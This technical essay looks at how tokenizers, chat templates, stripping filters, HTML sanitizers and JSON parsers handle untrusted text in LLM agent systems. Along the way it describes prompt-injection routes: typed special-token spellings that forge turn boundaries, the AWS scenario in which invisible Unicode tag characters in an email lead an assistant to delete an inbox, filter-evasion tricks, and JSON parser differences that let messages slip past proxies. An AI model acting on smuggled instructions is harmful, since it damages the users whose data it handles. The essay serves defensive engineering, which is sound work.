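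OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, has a more cautious default. Its `encode` function raises an error if the text contains the spelling of any special token. A developer can allow particular special tokens, so that matching text becomes those tokens, or turn the check off, so that it becomes ordinary tokens. Developers handle this check differently. LangChain's *from tiktoken encoder* describes a tool that splits long texts and counts their tokens, and it keeps the default of disallowing every special token. One text that mentions a special token can therefore stop the job, even though nobody was going to send the count to a model. PyTorch's torchtune, a library for training models further, turns the check off and encodes the spelling of special tokens as ordinary text.

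Harmony, the chat format that OpenAI designed for gpt-oss, handles text and format markers separately throughout its published library code. It encodes text with a tiktoken function that never produces special tokens, and format markers with a different function that raises an error unless each marker corresponds to exactly one token. A role name, such as "assistant", is ordinary text that follows a special start marker. A user who types "assistant" or "system" doesn't open a new message, because that requires the start marker, which typed text can't produce.

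Here too, the protection depends on the software. Anyone can run gpt-oss, so a company that hosts it may use its own template instead of OpenAI's library, and a template that joins strings would bring the problem back. OpenAI stresses that developers must use the format properly, but it cites performance as the reason.

Newer software seems to be moving toward handling text and special tokens separately. vLLM has a renderer for the Inkling model that builds the list of token IDs directly, without ever creating a joined string. The renderer requires every tokenizer to provide one function for text and another for special tokens. This protects users only if the text function treats markers as ordinary text, which is up to whoever writes the tokenizer.

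### Adding the boundary back to old templates

Replacing every template would be slow, because thousands of models already come with Jinja templates that produce strings. Some developers decided not to fix the problem. For example, Minja, a template library built for programs such as llama.cpp, listed fixing the "glaring Prompt injection risks" of current Jinja templates among its non-goals.

llama.cpp now has its own template engine, which tries to keep the old templates and recover the lost boundary. When a developer turns on a feature called input marking, the engine attaches a flag to every string that came from a message. If the template puts its own text next to a user's text, the engine keeps them as separate parts, each with its flag. The output is a list of parts in place of one string. In the invented format, the list would have three parts: `%USER%` from the template, the question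 from the user, and `%END%%MODEL%` from the template. The server can then recognize markers in the first and third parts and ignore them in the second.

The flag doesn't change tokenization, so the server still has to act on it. One of the two side effects the developers list affects templates that build a marker by placing the message's role field between two delimiters. Because the role name comes from the message, the engine treats it as input, and the marker no longer works. Even without the flag, an outsider who can set the role in these templates controls part of the marker.

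The other side effect again involves spaces. Many templates add a space before the content so that the tokenizer can merge it with the first word into one token. With input marking on, the space is marked as template text and the word as user input, so the tokenizer encodes them separately. The model then receives a slightly different token sequence from the one it saw in training. The llama.cpp developers don't report how much this affects performance.

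### What happens to someone who writes about markers?

People have good reasons to type these markers, such as debugging templates, writing documentation, or pasting logs into a chat to ask what went wrong. A coding agent may also open a tokenizer's source files, where the markers appear in plain text. The invented question "What does %MODEL% mean?" is a fair test of each choice.

| Choice | Treatment of the typed marker | Result |
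|---|---|---|
| Transformers default, on a joined string | Becomes a real marker | The question breaks in two |
| Transformers with `split_special_tokens=True`, on content only | Ordinary text | The model reads the question |
| tiktoken default | Rejection | The program gets an error |
| tiktoken with the check off, as in torchtune | Ordinary text | The model reads the question |
| mistral-common since the second tokenizer | Ordinary text | The model reads the question |
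| Harmony library | Ordinary text | The model reads the question |
| llama.cpp with input marking, if the server uses the flags | Ordinary text | The model reads the question |
| A filter that deletes markers | Stripping | The model reads "What does mean?" |

A text block can contain any string, so the question is valid input, and LangSec's rule of rejecting invalid input doesn't support tiktoken's default of rejecting it. That default makes the format narrower than its users need, and it lets anyone who can publish a web page easily make an agent fail when it reads the page. Rejection makes more sense for a narrowly defined field. The weather tool's place-name recognizer would refuse `%MODEL%` anyway, because a place name has no percent signs. Rejection is also a reasonable fallback for a developer who has to join strings, since an error does less harm than a forged boundary.

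For free text, encoding markers as ordinary text is the best of these choices. It preserves the user's words and keeps them from producing a special token. Text that resembles a marker can still influence the model, since the model can read the characters. Mistral's claim that control tokens make models "more robust against prompt injections" is therefore fair for forged boundaries, but not for instructions written in plain English.

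None of these tokenizers strips marker text from its input, but software can strip markers when it converts token numbers back into text. At that point, Mistral's library can leave special tokens out, keep them or raise an error. Leaving them out is usually right for a reply that a person will read. It is a poor choice for a security log, because if a typed marker became a real one on the way in, the log would omit the token that caused the trouble. If the special tokens are kept, a real marker and a typed one look identical in the log, so an investigator who needs to tell them apart has to keep the token numbers.

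Developers who strip markers from input usually filter it before it reaches the template. Besides failing as a security measure, deletion silently damages legitimate messages. The developer who asked about `%MODEL%` gets an answer to a question with its subject missing, and neither the developer nor the model has any sign that a word was removed.

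## Why does removing forbidden strings keep failing?

Stripping needs only a list of forbidden strings and a short loop:

1. Start at the first character of the text.
2. If a forbidden string begins here, skip past it. Otherwise copy this character to the output and move on by one.
3. At the end of the text, give the output to the next program.

The loop is appealing largely because it never returns an error, but it works only if the list of forbidden strings is complete, deleting them leaves nothing harmful behind, and the next program reads the text exactly as the filter did. Each of these assumptions fails often enough to have had its own entry since 2006 in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software mistakes hosted by the American nonprofit MITRE.

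### An incomplete list

The first entry, MITRE's *CWE-184*, covers protections that rely on an incomplete list of bad inputs. In its textbook example, a Java program tries to keep scripts out of a web page by deleting the word "script", but it looks only for lower-case letters, and browsers also accept capitals. In a real case, a web application blocked addresses beginning with "http" and "https" but not "ftp".

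Incomplete lists of forbidden strings have already caused vulnerabilities in AI software. One interface for generating text with language models rejected file names that contained certain characters. Its list lacked the backslash, which separates folders on Windows, so an attacker could delete any file on a Windows machine. Another list, in an agent platform, missed an alternative way of writing a file path, which let an attacker run commands on the machine.

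Developers often use a list of forbidden strings as a quick fix instead of dealing with the cause. Writing the list more carefully helps less than they might hope, because a list is complete only for a particular program that reads the text. The missing backslash, for example, did no harm on Linux. A gateway that removes special tokens needs a different list for every model it serves, and a new list whenever a provider changes its tokenizer. Even a complete list may not be enough, since researchers have found that removing all special tokens from users' input does not fully prevent their misuse.

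### When deletion creates the forbidden string

Suppose the only forbidden string is AB, and the input is AABB. The filter copies the first A, skips the AB in the middle, and copies the last B. This joins two letters that were apart in the input, so the output is AB, the string the filter was supposed to remove.

MITRE's *CWE-182* calls this the collapse of data into an unsafe value. Published cases include web servers that deleted parts of file paths and a filter that deleted one script tag from inside another.

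The obvious repair is to run the filter again until nothing changes:

```text
AAABBB  ->  AABB  ->  AB  ->  (empty)
```

Repeatedly removing forbidden strings until none remain always ends, because every pass that deletes something shortens the text. If the text has n characters and the shortest forbidden string has m, there can be at most n/m deleting passes, plus a last one to confirm that nothing is left. The work can grow with the square of the text's length. For example, if the forbidden string is AB, a row of A's followed by equally many B's loses only one pair per pass. A filter with a stack can remove them all in one pass by treating A as an opening bracket and B as a closing one.

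When the loop ends, the output contains no string on the list, which is enough for some purposes. But the output can depend on the order in which strings are deleted. If AB and BC are both forbidden and the input is ABC, a filter that deletes AB first leaves C, and one that deletes BC first leaves A. Two programs that correctly apply the same list can therefore produce different messages from the same input.

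Two methods avoid the joining problem without a loop. The first replaces each forbidden string with a placeholder that appears in none of them. If AB is forbidden, AABB becomes A_B, so the outer letters don't join to form a new AB. The second method forbids only single characters. Deleting a character can't turn its neighbors into a different character, so one pass is enough. This method works only if the filter and the programming language use the same definition of a character.

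### Filtering before decoding

Repeated deletion also doesn't protect against a program that changes the text later. Suppose the next program reads X as A. The input XB doesn't contain AB, so the filter deletes nothing and stops after one pass, but the next program reads the input as AB.

MITRE's *CWE-180* covers this mistake of validating input before canonicalizing it (converting it to one agreed form). In one published case, a product checked a web address for angle brackets before decoding the number codes that can stand for them.

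JSON allows the same evasion, since a writer can give any character by its number. The letter A can appear as `A` or as `\u0041`, so a filter that searches a message's raw bytes for `AB` will miss `\u0041B`. In OpenAI's format, a tool call's arguments are held in a string that must be decoded a second time. A filter in the gateway runs before any of this decoding.

MITRE advises decoding input before checking it, and making sure that no program decodes the same input twice. This applies to lists of permitted inputs too. In MITRE's sample code, a program accepts only file paths that begin with the name of a safe folder, but it checks the path before resolving the part that means "go up one folder", so a path can pass the check and then lead out of the safe folder. A strict recognizer that checked input too early would fail in the same way, so this error is an argument against stripping mainly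 because developers tend to put filters at the edge of a system, where text arrives in its least decoded form.

### Damage to ordinary text

A filter can do harm even if no attacker ever tries to defeat it. The Java program that deletes "script" would turn "prescription" into "preion". If it were run on the raw JSON of an agent message, it would also rename every tool's `description` field to `deion`. Software that ignores unknown fields would accept the message, and the model would receive a list of tools with no explanation of what they do.

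As with the deleted `%MODEL%`, nobody gets a warning that text was removed. People who write about code, security or markup lose the most text.

A longer list of forbidden strings catches more attacks but also more harmless words. When the list contains whole words and phrases, developers must soon choose between one too short to protect anyone and one that users complain about. The choice is easier for characters that almost nobody types, so invisible characters are a fair test of how well stripping can work.

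### Invisible characters in Java

Unicode, the standard that covers nearly all the world's scripts, gives each character a number called a code point, and has room for about 1.1 million of them. UTF-16, one way to store these numbers, uses 16-bit units, each with only 65,536 possible values. Characters with higher numbers therefore take two units, called a surrogate pair. UTF-16 reserves 1,024 values for the first unit of a pair (the high surrogate) and another 1,024 for the second (the low surrogate), which gives 1,048,576 combinations.

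The grinning-face emoji, for example, is character number 128,512. Subtracting 65,536 leaves 62,976, which is 61 × 1,024 + 512. UTF-16 therefore stores the emoji as high surrogate 61 followed by low surrogate 512, with both numbered from zero. Neither half is a character by itself. Java strings are sequences of 16-bit units like these.

Amazon Web Services' *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* deals with tag characters, a block of 128 invisible code points. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text. Today they also appear in the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales, each of which is a black flag followed by invisible letters for the region. A person reading an email can't see tag characters, but a language model can read them as letters. In the article's scenario, a user asks an assistant to summarize an email, and an instruction hidden in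 the email gets the assistant to delete the whole inbox.

A commonly suggested Java filter drops tag characters in a single pass, one code point at a time, but its output can still contain them. Deleting single characters this way is safe when each is stored as one unit, but Java stores each tag character as two, a high surrogate followed by a low surrogate. If the input has a lone high surrogate just before a tag character and a lone low surrogate just after it, the filter deletes the tag character and copies the lone surrogates to the output, where they can form a new tag character. In the same way, removing AB from the middle of AABB leaves AB.

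AWS's new filter repeats until the text stops changing, and it also deletes surrogates that have no partner. In AWS's code, this deletion makes the repetition unnecessary, although AWS presents the repetition as the essential part. The first pass removes every unpaired surrogate, so none remain to join up, and the next pass has nothing left to remove. The new filter also corrects a boundary error in the older one, which kept the first and last code points of the block.

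Text with a lone surrogate isn't valid UTF-16, so a program that rejected malformed text on arrival would have stopped this input without checking for tag characters. A single pass would then have been enough for the rest. Python comes close to this by default, since AWS notes that it raises an error for unpaired surrogates unless a developer allows them. Python also stores strings as whole code points, so deletion can't join two surrogates into a new character. AWS still removes lone surrogates in its Python version, because many models can recombine two adjacent ones.

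The remedy also damages some legitimate text. AWS acknowledges that the flags of England, Scotland and Wales can reach the model as plain black flags, and considers this a minor drawback. It doesn't mention that its Java code also deletes some valid characters. The code cuts each code point down to 16 bits before testing whether it is a lone surrogate, which makes some other characters look like surrogates. These include the symbols of SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and about two thousand rare Chinese characters. Few users would notice, but the example shows that even a ten-line filter written by security engineers can easily delete the wrong thing.

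AWS also offers a Guardrails setting that blocks messages containing tag characters instead of cleaning them, and it advises developers to test the setting on their normal traffic for false alarms. A small recognizer could avoid most of the trade-off by accepting tag characters only in the exact sequences that spell known flags.

### Cleaning HTML with one parser and displaying it with another

The longest public record of attempts to make stripping work comes from HTML sanitizers. Many websites let users post text with some formatting, such as bold type or links. HTML, the language of web pages, mixes text with markup and can contain scripts that the browser runs. If an attacker gets a script into a comment, it runs in the browser of everyone who reads the comment and can act with their access to the site. Security researchers call this cross-site scripting (XSS). According to Mozilla's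 *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, it has ranked among the top three web vulnerabilities for nearly a decade.

A site that doesn't allow formatting can escape its users' text, so that the browser displays angle brackets literally instead of reading them as markup. Allowing some formatting, such as bold type, is harder because the site needs a sanitizer, a program that separates harmless markup from dangerous markup.

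Some developers write their own sanitizers with a few search-and-replace rules. In *Hand Sanitizers in the Wild*, Klein, Barber and colleagues (2022) studied these homemade sanitizers on real websites. Their software automatically produced working attacks against 51.3% of the vulnerable ones, and most of the sanitizers they examined would fail to stop XSS in even a slightly different context.

Serious sanitizers parse the HTML into a tree instead of searching for strings. They remove the elements that their rules forbid (often everything outside a list of permitted elements) and write the tree back out as text. The website sends this text to the browser, which parses it again. Removing whole elements from a tree avoids the simple AABB failure, but it relies on both parsers building the same tree.

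Sanitizers and browsers often interpret the same HTML differently. HTML parsing never fails, because browsers try to display every page, even a broken one, by moving, closing or dropping elements. The rules for these repairs are long and depend on context. Inside some elements, the browser treats everything as plain text. Inside embedded drawings and formulas, it follows different rules until certain elements switch it back. For at least one element, `noscript`, the correct interpretation depends on whether the browser has scripting turned on, which a program on the server can't observe. If the sanitizer copies out part of the input unchanged because it parsed it as harmless text, but the browser parses it as markup, a script gets through. The sanitizer and the browser are in the same position as the certificate authority and the browser in the X.509 cases, or a guard and an executor.

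### What the 2024 study measured

In *Parse Me, Baby, One More Time* (2024), Klein and Johns investigated how common these disagreements are. They picked 47 elements with awkward parsing rules from the HTML standard, then wrote a generator that surrounds a simple script with up to 25 layers of difficult markup. They gave each of the 12 million different fragments it produced to 11 sanitizers in five programming languages, with default settings and, where possible, with looser ones that permitted more elements. They then loaded the results into Chromium, Firefox and WebKit (the engine of Safari) to see whether the script ran. The process took two weeks on a large server.

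Nine of the 11 sanitizers let a script through, six of them with default settings. The other three failed only with looser settings, but most bypasses required just one or two extra elements to be allowed, and many real websites would allow them.

Klein and Johns also measured how closely each sanitizer's tree matched the browser's. They listed every path from root to end point in each tree, then divided the number of shared paths by the number of distinct paths across both trees. If two trees have three paths each and share two of them, the score is 2/(3 + 3 − 2), or 0.5. Identical trees score 1. The scores below are for Chromium.

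| Sanitizer | Match with the browser's tree | Did a script get through? |
|---|---|---|
| rgrove/sanitize | 0.94 | with looser settings |
| HtmlSanitizer | 0.90 | with looser settings |
| DOMPurify, on a server | 0.87 | with looser settings, or by default with an outdated parser |
| AntiSamy | 0.58 | by default |
| Typo3 html-sanitizer | 0.52 | by default |
| JSoup | 0.51 | with looser settings |
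| google-caja-sanitizer | 0.50 | by default |
| sanitize-html | 0.39 | no |
| sanitizer | 0.36 | by default |
| loofah | 0.22 | no |
| HtmlRuleSanitizer | 0.15 | by default |

The two sanitizers that were not bypassed were among the worst parsers in the test, while the most accurate one was vulnerable. Unlike the others, these two escaped all the text in the tree when they wrote their output, so anything they had parsed as text stayed text in the browser. By Klein and Johns's count, consistent escaping would have prevented all but two of the 16 bypasses they list. Sanitizers that parse their input incorrectly still tend to delete or rearrange harmless parts of it, and all 11 did this to some extent.

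A sanitizer can also make harmless input dangerous. Of the 12 million fragments, 19,843 were harmless when loaded directly but ran a script after a sanitizer had cleaned them. In one case, DOMPurify (a popular sanitizer that runs mainly in browsers) was using an old version of a separate parsing library. The input contained escaped markup, which a browser would have displayed as text. As in the earlier decoding failure, the markup was decoded after the check, but this time the sanitizer's own parsing library did it while writing out the result, which made the markup live. Updating DOMPurify didn't fix this, because developers had to update the parsing library separately. Projects from Mozilla and Grafana Labs used the vulnerable combination until Klein and Johns notified them.

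The main finding is that every sanitizer showed disagreement, and automated testing was enough to exploit it in most of them. The counts don't estimate how often attacks succeed on real websites, because the generator deliberately made fragments that were hard to parse. Nor do they rank the sanitizers by safety, since one that fails on a handful of fragments is as open to a determined attacker as one that fails on thousands. Two of the nine sanitizers were also abandoned projects.

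In *Parse Me Baby One More Time*, a talk about the study, Klein describes a similar flaw in HotCRP, a paper-reviewing site that several leading computer-security conferences use. All the conferences on the site share login data, so a script on one conference's page could have collected a visitor's password for the others.

Better parsers would help, but Klein and Johns doubt that anyone can build a server-side sanitizer that is both accurate and secure. Browsers handle the same HTML differently. In the mode that browsers use to insert HTML into an existing page, 668,897 fragments ran their script in Chromium and only 497,941 in Firefox, which departed from the standard in its handling of embedded drawings and formulas. A server usually doesn't know which browser or which mode will read its output. Klein and Johns recommend a second line of defense, a policy that tells the browser which scripts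 it may run, so that a script that gets past the sanitizer won't run. Mozilla helped start the standard for these policies in 2009 and concedes that too few sites adopted it, because adopting it often means rebuilding the site.

### Moving the sanitizer into the browser

The Sanitizer API, a set of functions built into the browser, removes the second parse. Braun, who works on browser security at Mozilla, first wanted a function that takes a string and returns a clean one, as DOMPurify does (*Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, 2025). That version never shipped because the browser would have had to parse the returned string again in a particular place on the page, which can change what the string means. Braun describes the old combination of two different parses as an accidental weird machine.

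The function that did ship, `setHTML`, returns nothing. A developer calls it on the element that will hold the content. The browser parses the input once, using the rules for that element, removes what isn't allowed from the resulting tree, and puts that same tree on the page. The cleaned content never becomes text again, so it can't be parsed a second time with a different result.

The browser's sanitizer API still strips content. In Mozilla's example, it keeps a greeting's heading and removes the image. Developers can change which elements the browser keeps, but Alfy (2026), a web developer, points out that the safe functions remove anything that could run a script, however they are configured. A sanitizer inside the browser changes together with the parser, while the maintainers of sanitizer libraries have had to keep up with every browser release. Alfy expects the API to relieve them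 of that work.

WHATWG's *Dynamic markup insertion*, the part of the HTML standard that defines these functions, pairs the safe ones with others that do no sanitizing by default and have names ending in "Unsafe". The names help reviewers find risky code, but they don't prevent developers from writing it.

Browser support for the standardized Sanitizer API was still partial in 2026. Firefox 148 shipped it first, on February 24 according to Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API*. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146, but Web Platform DX still marked both as unsupported in June. Safari lacks the API, and Lee's (2025) request to its engine developers, *Implement Sanitizer API*, was filed in December 2025 and still open the following April. Sites with visitors on browsers without the API therefore still need a sanitizer library.

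The API also doesn't help with HTML that a server cleans and sends out as text, which is the situation Klein and Johns studied. Agent messages are closer to that situation than to `setHTML`, because a gateway that removes something from a message has to write the message out again for the next program, which has its own parser. An application can use the API's approach only in the steps it runs itself, by cleaning a parsed message and passing on the parsed object instead of a string.

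### When is stripping good enough?

Stripping forbidden strings takes a few lines of code, runs quickly, and requires no agreement with whoever sends the data. It also lets an agent keep working when its input contains a harmless error. If an agent is summarizing two hundred emails and one contains a stray control character from an old mail program, deleting the character is more useful than refusing the email, since the sender will never know about the problem and can't fix it.

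Removing forbidden strings generally works well against accidents. Text pasted from documents and web pages is full of stray invisible characters, but no one put them there to evade a filter. Deletion works best on single characters that have no legitimate use in the field, after a program has decoded the text and checked that its encoding is valid. Under those conditions, one pass is enough and little of value is lost. A developer who has to delete longer strings can repeat the deletion until nothing changes, or replace each string with a placeholder, which also shows the reader that something is missing. With any of these methods, the next step should validate the output as new input, because the text has changed.

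Rejecting invalid input is better than repairing it when a field is narrowly defined, such as the weather tool's place names, or when a mistake would have real effects. A program that repairs a file path before deleting the file could delete the wrong file. If a model sent the bad path, it can retry after the rejection.

Escaping is usually the right way to handle free text, but escaping for the wrong program can make matters worse. MITRE gives the example of a program that escapes a username for HTML and then puts it into a system command. The HTML code for an apostrophe ends in a semicolon, so escaping an apostrophe adds the character an attacker needs to start a new command.

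A list of forbidden strings is still useful for detection. MITRE recommends such lists for noticing suspicious activity and for deciding which inputs are malformed enough to reject outright. A gateway could log every message that contains the spelling of a special token and forward it unchanged to software that encodes it safely. A gap in the list would then lead to a missed warning, and a false match would take someone a minute to review but wouldn't remove any text from the message.

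## Why do two libraries read the same message differently?

HTML sanitizers and browsers differ in how they parse the same text partly because HTML's parsing rules are long and full of exceptions. JSON parsers also differ, even though JSON's grammar takes up only about a page. The JSON standard defines which texts are valid but leaves part of their meaning to whoever writes the parser.

### What JSON leaves open

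Suppose a call to the weather tool contains the `unit` field twice, first as celsius and then as fahrenheit. In *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (RFC 8259), the current Internet standard, Bray (2017) writes that the names in an object "SHOULD be unique." The capitalized SHOULD marks a recommendation, not a requirement, so the repeated field doesn't make the text invalid. Bray calls the behavior of software that receives such an object "unpredictable". Many parsers keep only the last copy, others report an error, and some return every copy. The user could therefore get the temperature in either unit, or get an error.

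The same standard says a parser MUST accept every text that fits the grammar, and the grammar allows repeated names, which makes it awkward for a strict parser to reject them. A parser may also accept forms that aren't JSON, and may set its own limits on the size of a text, the depth of nesting, the range of numbers and the contents of strings. Two parsers can therefore both follow the standard even if one accepts a message and the other rejects it. ECMA-404, a parallel standard with the same grammar, is even looser about repeated names. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2025), a reader reported this mismatch as an error in October 2025, and a reviewer rejected the report the next day.

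*An Exploration of JSON Interoperability Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 49 JSON parsers by the security firm Bishop Fox, suggests that the standard is permissive because its committee didn't want to break parsers that were already in use. When an object repeats a name, seven of the parsers keep the first value, though none of the seven is the most popular parser in its language. One Java library returned the first value when a program read it, but wrote out the second when it turned the object back into text.

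Parsers can also differ in how they handle letter case. In JSON, `unit` and `Unit` are two different names. Some parsers return a generic object that keeps the names as written, so a program that looks up `unit` finds nothing if the message contains only `Unit`. Others fill in the fields of a data type that the programmer declared. If they ignore letter case when matching names to fields, they put the value of `Unit` into the `unit` field.

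JSON numbers can have any number of digits, but most programming languages store numbers in a fixed amount of memory. The usual format, double precision, holds 53 binary digits. It can distinguish every whole number up to 2^53 − 1, or 9,007,199,254,740,991, from its neighbors, but it can't represent some larger ones. A parser that uses this format rounds 9,007,199,254,740,993 to 9,007,199,254,740,992, while Python's parser keeps all the digits. If the number identifies a customer's order, programs using the two parsers will look up different orders. Bishop Fox found even larger differences with a very long number, which some parsers returned exactly, some rounded, and some turned into zero.

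A sender may also write a number as text, such as `"12"`, where the schema asks for an integer. These are different types in JSON. Some libraries convert the text to a number, and others reject the call. The JSON standard has no rule for this because it doesn't cover what an application expects in each field.

Finally, a program may read a message before all of it has arrived. Some libraries can parse unfinished text so that an application can show the user its progress while a provider streams a tool call's arguments. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave six parsers argument texts cut off at ten points. When the cut fell inside the number 12, LangChain's partial parser closed the object and returned 1. Another framework passed the unfinished text along, and strict parsers rejected it. A wrong digit is harmless on a progress display, but 1 is a valid count, so a program that acts on it cannot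 detect that the rest is missing.

### What a stricter profile fixes

A remedy for several of these problems is older than the current standard. Bray (2015), in *The I-JSON Message Format*, defines a restricted form of JSON for Internet protocols. Every I-JSON message is valid JSON, but it has to meet extra conditions:

- An object must not contain the same name twice, and the comparison takes place after the parser has decoded any escaped characters.
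- Text must not contain lone surrogates, the unpaired halves of characters that defeated the Java filter.
- Numbers should not need more range or precision than double precision provides, and a sender can't expect a receiver to treat integers beyond 2^53 − 1 as exact.

Receivers may reject messages that break these rules, and a protocol can require them to. Bray adds that the protocol should then give the receiver a way to report the problem to the sender.

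I-JSON removes the ambiguity of repeated names, but it doesn't fully solve the problem with large numbers. Bray recommends sending them as text, which works if the receiver knows that the text stands for a number. The two programs then have to agree on how to convert the text to a number.

Parsers can also disagree about letter case. A message with both `unit` and `Unit` is valid I-JSON because the names differ. Bray recommends that receivers ignore names they don't recognize, so that designers can add fields without breaking older software. Under that policy, a parser that matches names exactly ignores `Unit`, while one that disregards letter case uses it. Rejecting unknown names, as LangSec recommends, closes this gap but makes the protocol harder to extend.

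These rules help only where a protocol adopts them. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend that MCP require every set of arguments to have a single valid reading.

### Go's two JSON parsers

The programming language Go is often used for gateways and other network software. Its original JSON package, `encoding/json`, is the fifth most imported package in the language. In June 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits compared it with a proposed replacement and with Go parsers for the data formats XML and YAML in *Unexpected security footguns in Go's parsers*. The table gives the main results, with each parser on its default settings.

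| Does the parser accept or ignore this? | JSON | JSON v2 | XML | YAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated names | yes, keeps the last | no | yes, keeps the last | no |
| Differences in letter case | yes | no | no | no |
| Unknown names | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stray text before the data | no | no | yes | no |
| Stray text after the data | only when reading a stream | no | yes | no |

Go's JSON parser keeps the last copy of a repeated name, as most JSON parsers do. But it also ignores letter case when matching names, which Trail of Bits considers its most serious flaw because the default parsers of JavaScript, Python, Rust, Ruby and Java, and every other parser the firm tested, do not. According to Go's documentation, the parser preferred an exact match, but in the firm's tests it used the last matching name even if the letter case was wrong and the exact name also appeared. Developers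 could not turn this off, although people had complained about its security effects since at least 2016.

The maintainers agreed about the flaws but could not simply correct them, because Go promises that programs written for version 1 of the language will keep working, and some may depend on the loose matching. They therefore wrote a second package, described in *A new experimental Go API for JSON* (Tsai, Martí and colleagues, 2025), which rejects repeated names and matches letter case exactly. As evidence that repeated names are dangerous, they cite a 2017 vulnerability in the database CouchDB. Two of its parsers resolved a repeated name differently, which let users make themselves administrators.

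Go added the new package to its standard library in August 2026 (The Go Blog, *Go 1.27 is released*). The old package now runs on the new code but keeps its old behavior, and according to Go's release notes, nobody is required to switch. The standard library therefore contains two JSON parsers that are designed to read some texts differently.

### Two repairs to the MCP Go SDK

The official MCP library for Go used the old package to read protocol messages, so it ignored the letter case of field names. JSON-RPC, on which MCP is based, defines exact names. A proxy that looked for those exact names could miss a message that the Go library would accept. According to OSV's *GHSA-wvj2-96wp-fq3f* (2026), the MCP libraries for TypeScript and Python match letter case and would have rejected the same message. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* (February 25, 2026), in the US government's vulnerability database,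 rates the flaw 7.0 out of 10.

Version 1.3.1 of the SDK fixed this by replacing Go's package with an outside library, segmentio/encoding, and matching letter case exactly. But the new library ignored an invisible character at the end of a name, so it treated some distinct names as equal. When two such names appeared in one object, the later value replaced the earlier one. GitLab's advisory on this flaw, *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026), is dated March 19, about three weeks after the first advisory. The library's maintainers corrected the matching in version 0.5.4, which the SDK adopted in release 1.4.1.

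Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec reported both flaws. Both advisories warn that proxies may miss a message and that other MCP libraries would reject it. Docker Scout's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* classifies the second flaw partly as a vulnerable third-party component, which is accurate but understates the cause. The first repair changed which names counted as equal but kept the rule that the last copy replaces earlier ones. If the new parser had rejected any object in which two names matched the same field, the faulty comparison would have caused an error in those cases instead of a silent replacement.

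### A gateway that rewrites what it read

The third advisory concerns Envoy AI Gateway, the program that also dropped images in translation. According to GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (May 19, 2026), versions before 0.6.0 ignored letter case when reading MCP messages, partly because they used the MCP Go SDK's parser.

The SDK only read the messages, but the gateway also rewrote them. After choosing a value, the gateway built a new message containing only what it had read, under standard names, and sent that to the server. A program that inspected the original before it reached the gateway might have read it differently, but the new message was regular and contained no sign that the original could be read two ways.

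Rewriting a message this way is often recommended as a defense because it leaves later programs with only one reading, but it doesn't protect programs that come before the rewrite. A check placed before the gateway inspects the original message rather than the one the server will get. The advisory rates the flaw at only 3.7 out of 10, and exploiting it requires an earlier layer of checks that reads names exactly. Operators who add such a layer usually do so because they care about security, so the low score should not reassure them much.

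### Comparing parsers by experiment

Each of these advisories describes one component. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz systematically compared twelve parser configurations and five schema validators to find out how common such disagreements are across the software that agents use. They published the comparison in November 2026.

The test program gives identical bytes to every parser. A thin wrapper around each parser runs its real code and returns either the parsed tool call or a rejection. The wrapper writes the call in a fixed form, with names in alphabetical order and a label for each value's type, so that differences in formatting don't count as disagreements. A separate program compares the results. It records a disagreement if both parsers accept the input but return different calls, and a split if one accepts and the other rejects. This program doesn't parse JSON, so it can't add its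 own interpretation.

All the inputs were for one small tool with three arguments. The parsers all agreed on the ordinary calls, which served as controls. The difficult inputs included 22 with repeated or disguised keys. A disguised key is a name that some parsers treat as a declared field and others don't. One of the twelve parser configurations existed only for the experiment. The other eleven form 55 pairs, and 43 of those pairs read at least one of the 22 inputs differently.

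The groups that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz describe account for all 43:

| Pairs that disagreed | Number | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Six parsers that return generic objects, against five that fill declared fields | 30 | letter case |
| Three Go parsers, against two official MCP SDKs | 6 | letter case |
| Python's parser set to keep the first copy, against the other five that return generic objects | 5 | which copy wins |
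| segmentio/encoding before its March repair, against the two other Go parsers | 2 | distinct names treated as equal |

The three Go parsers are the old standard package, segmentio/encoding before it was fixed, and segmentio/encoding after the fix. When tested by itself, segmentio/encoding also ignored letter case, so the MCP Go SDK presumably used it with a stricter setting.

Each of the 43 pairs disagreed on at least one input, but the inputs were chosen to provoke disagreement, so the count doesn't estimate how many real calls go wrong. The eleven parsers also aren't independent, since three are Python's parser with different settings and two are versions of the same library. In some pairs, one program finds a field missing and the other fills in a default, which may lead only to an error or an unremarkable result. Even so, the whole pattern follows from two design choices that anyone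 choosing a parser can look up: which copy of a repeated field it keeps, and which field names it treats as equal.

These choices are hard to predict from the programming language. Two Go parsers disagreed, while two official MCP SDKs agreed on all 22 inputs. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz call these SDKs X and R, and withhold their names while the maintainers deal with open reports.

The same two SDKs differed in how they handled types. Of the 24 type inputs, 22 were accepted by at least one SDK, and 21 of those were rejected by the other. SDK X converts the text "12" to a number and accepts very large integers, while SDK R rejects both. Twenty of the 24 inputs were large integers, so the 21 splits come from only two differences in behavior. A split is less dangerous than both programs accepting a message but reading it differently, because a call that either program rejects usually fails.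 The worse case was an unnamed serving program that accepted the large integers but lost their last digits.

Every pair of parsers agreed on the three inputs with escaped characters, because all JSON parsers decode escapes the same way. Disagreements on these inputs arise only with programs that search the raw text, as in the earlier cases of filtering before decoding.

### Differences that need no attacker

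Ordinary software and ordinary model output also produce these differences. Suppose the weather tool's schema, where `unit` is optional, also gave it a default of celsius. If the model leaves the field out, a program that fills in defaults reads a request for celsius, and one that doesn't reads a request with no unit. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested six commercial models on a tool with an optional field, with 40 calls each. Five left the field out every time. With OpenAI's strict mode, which forces the model's output to fit the schema, every call was complete.

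The missing field hardly matters for a weather lookup, but it would for an email tool whose optional `recipients` field defaulted to the whole company. Someone approving the call from a screen that showed only the fields the model wrote would not see the recipients.

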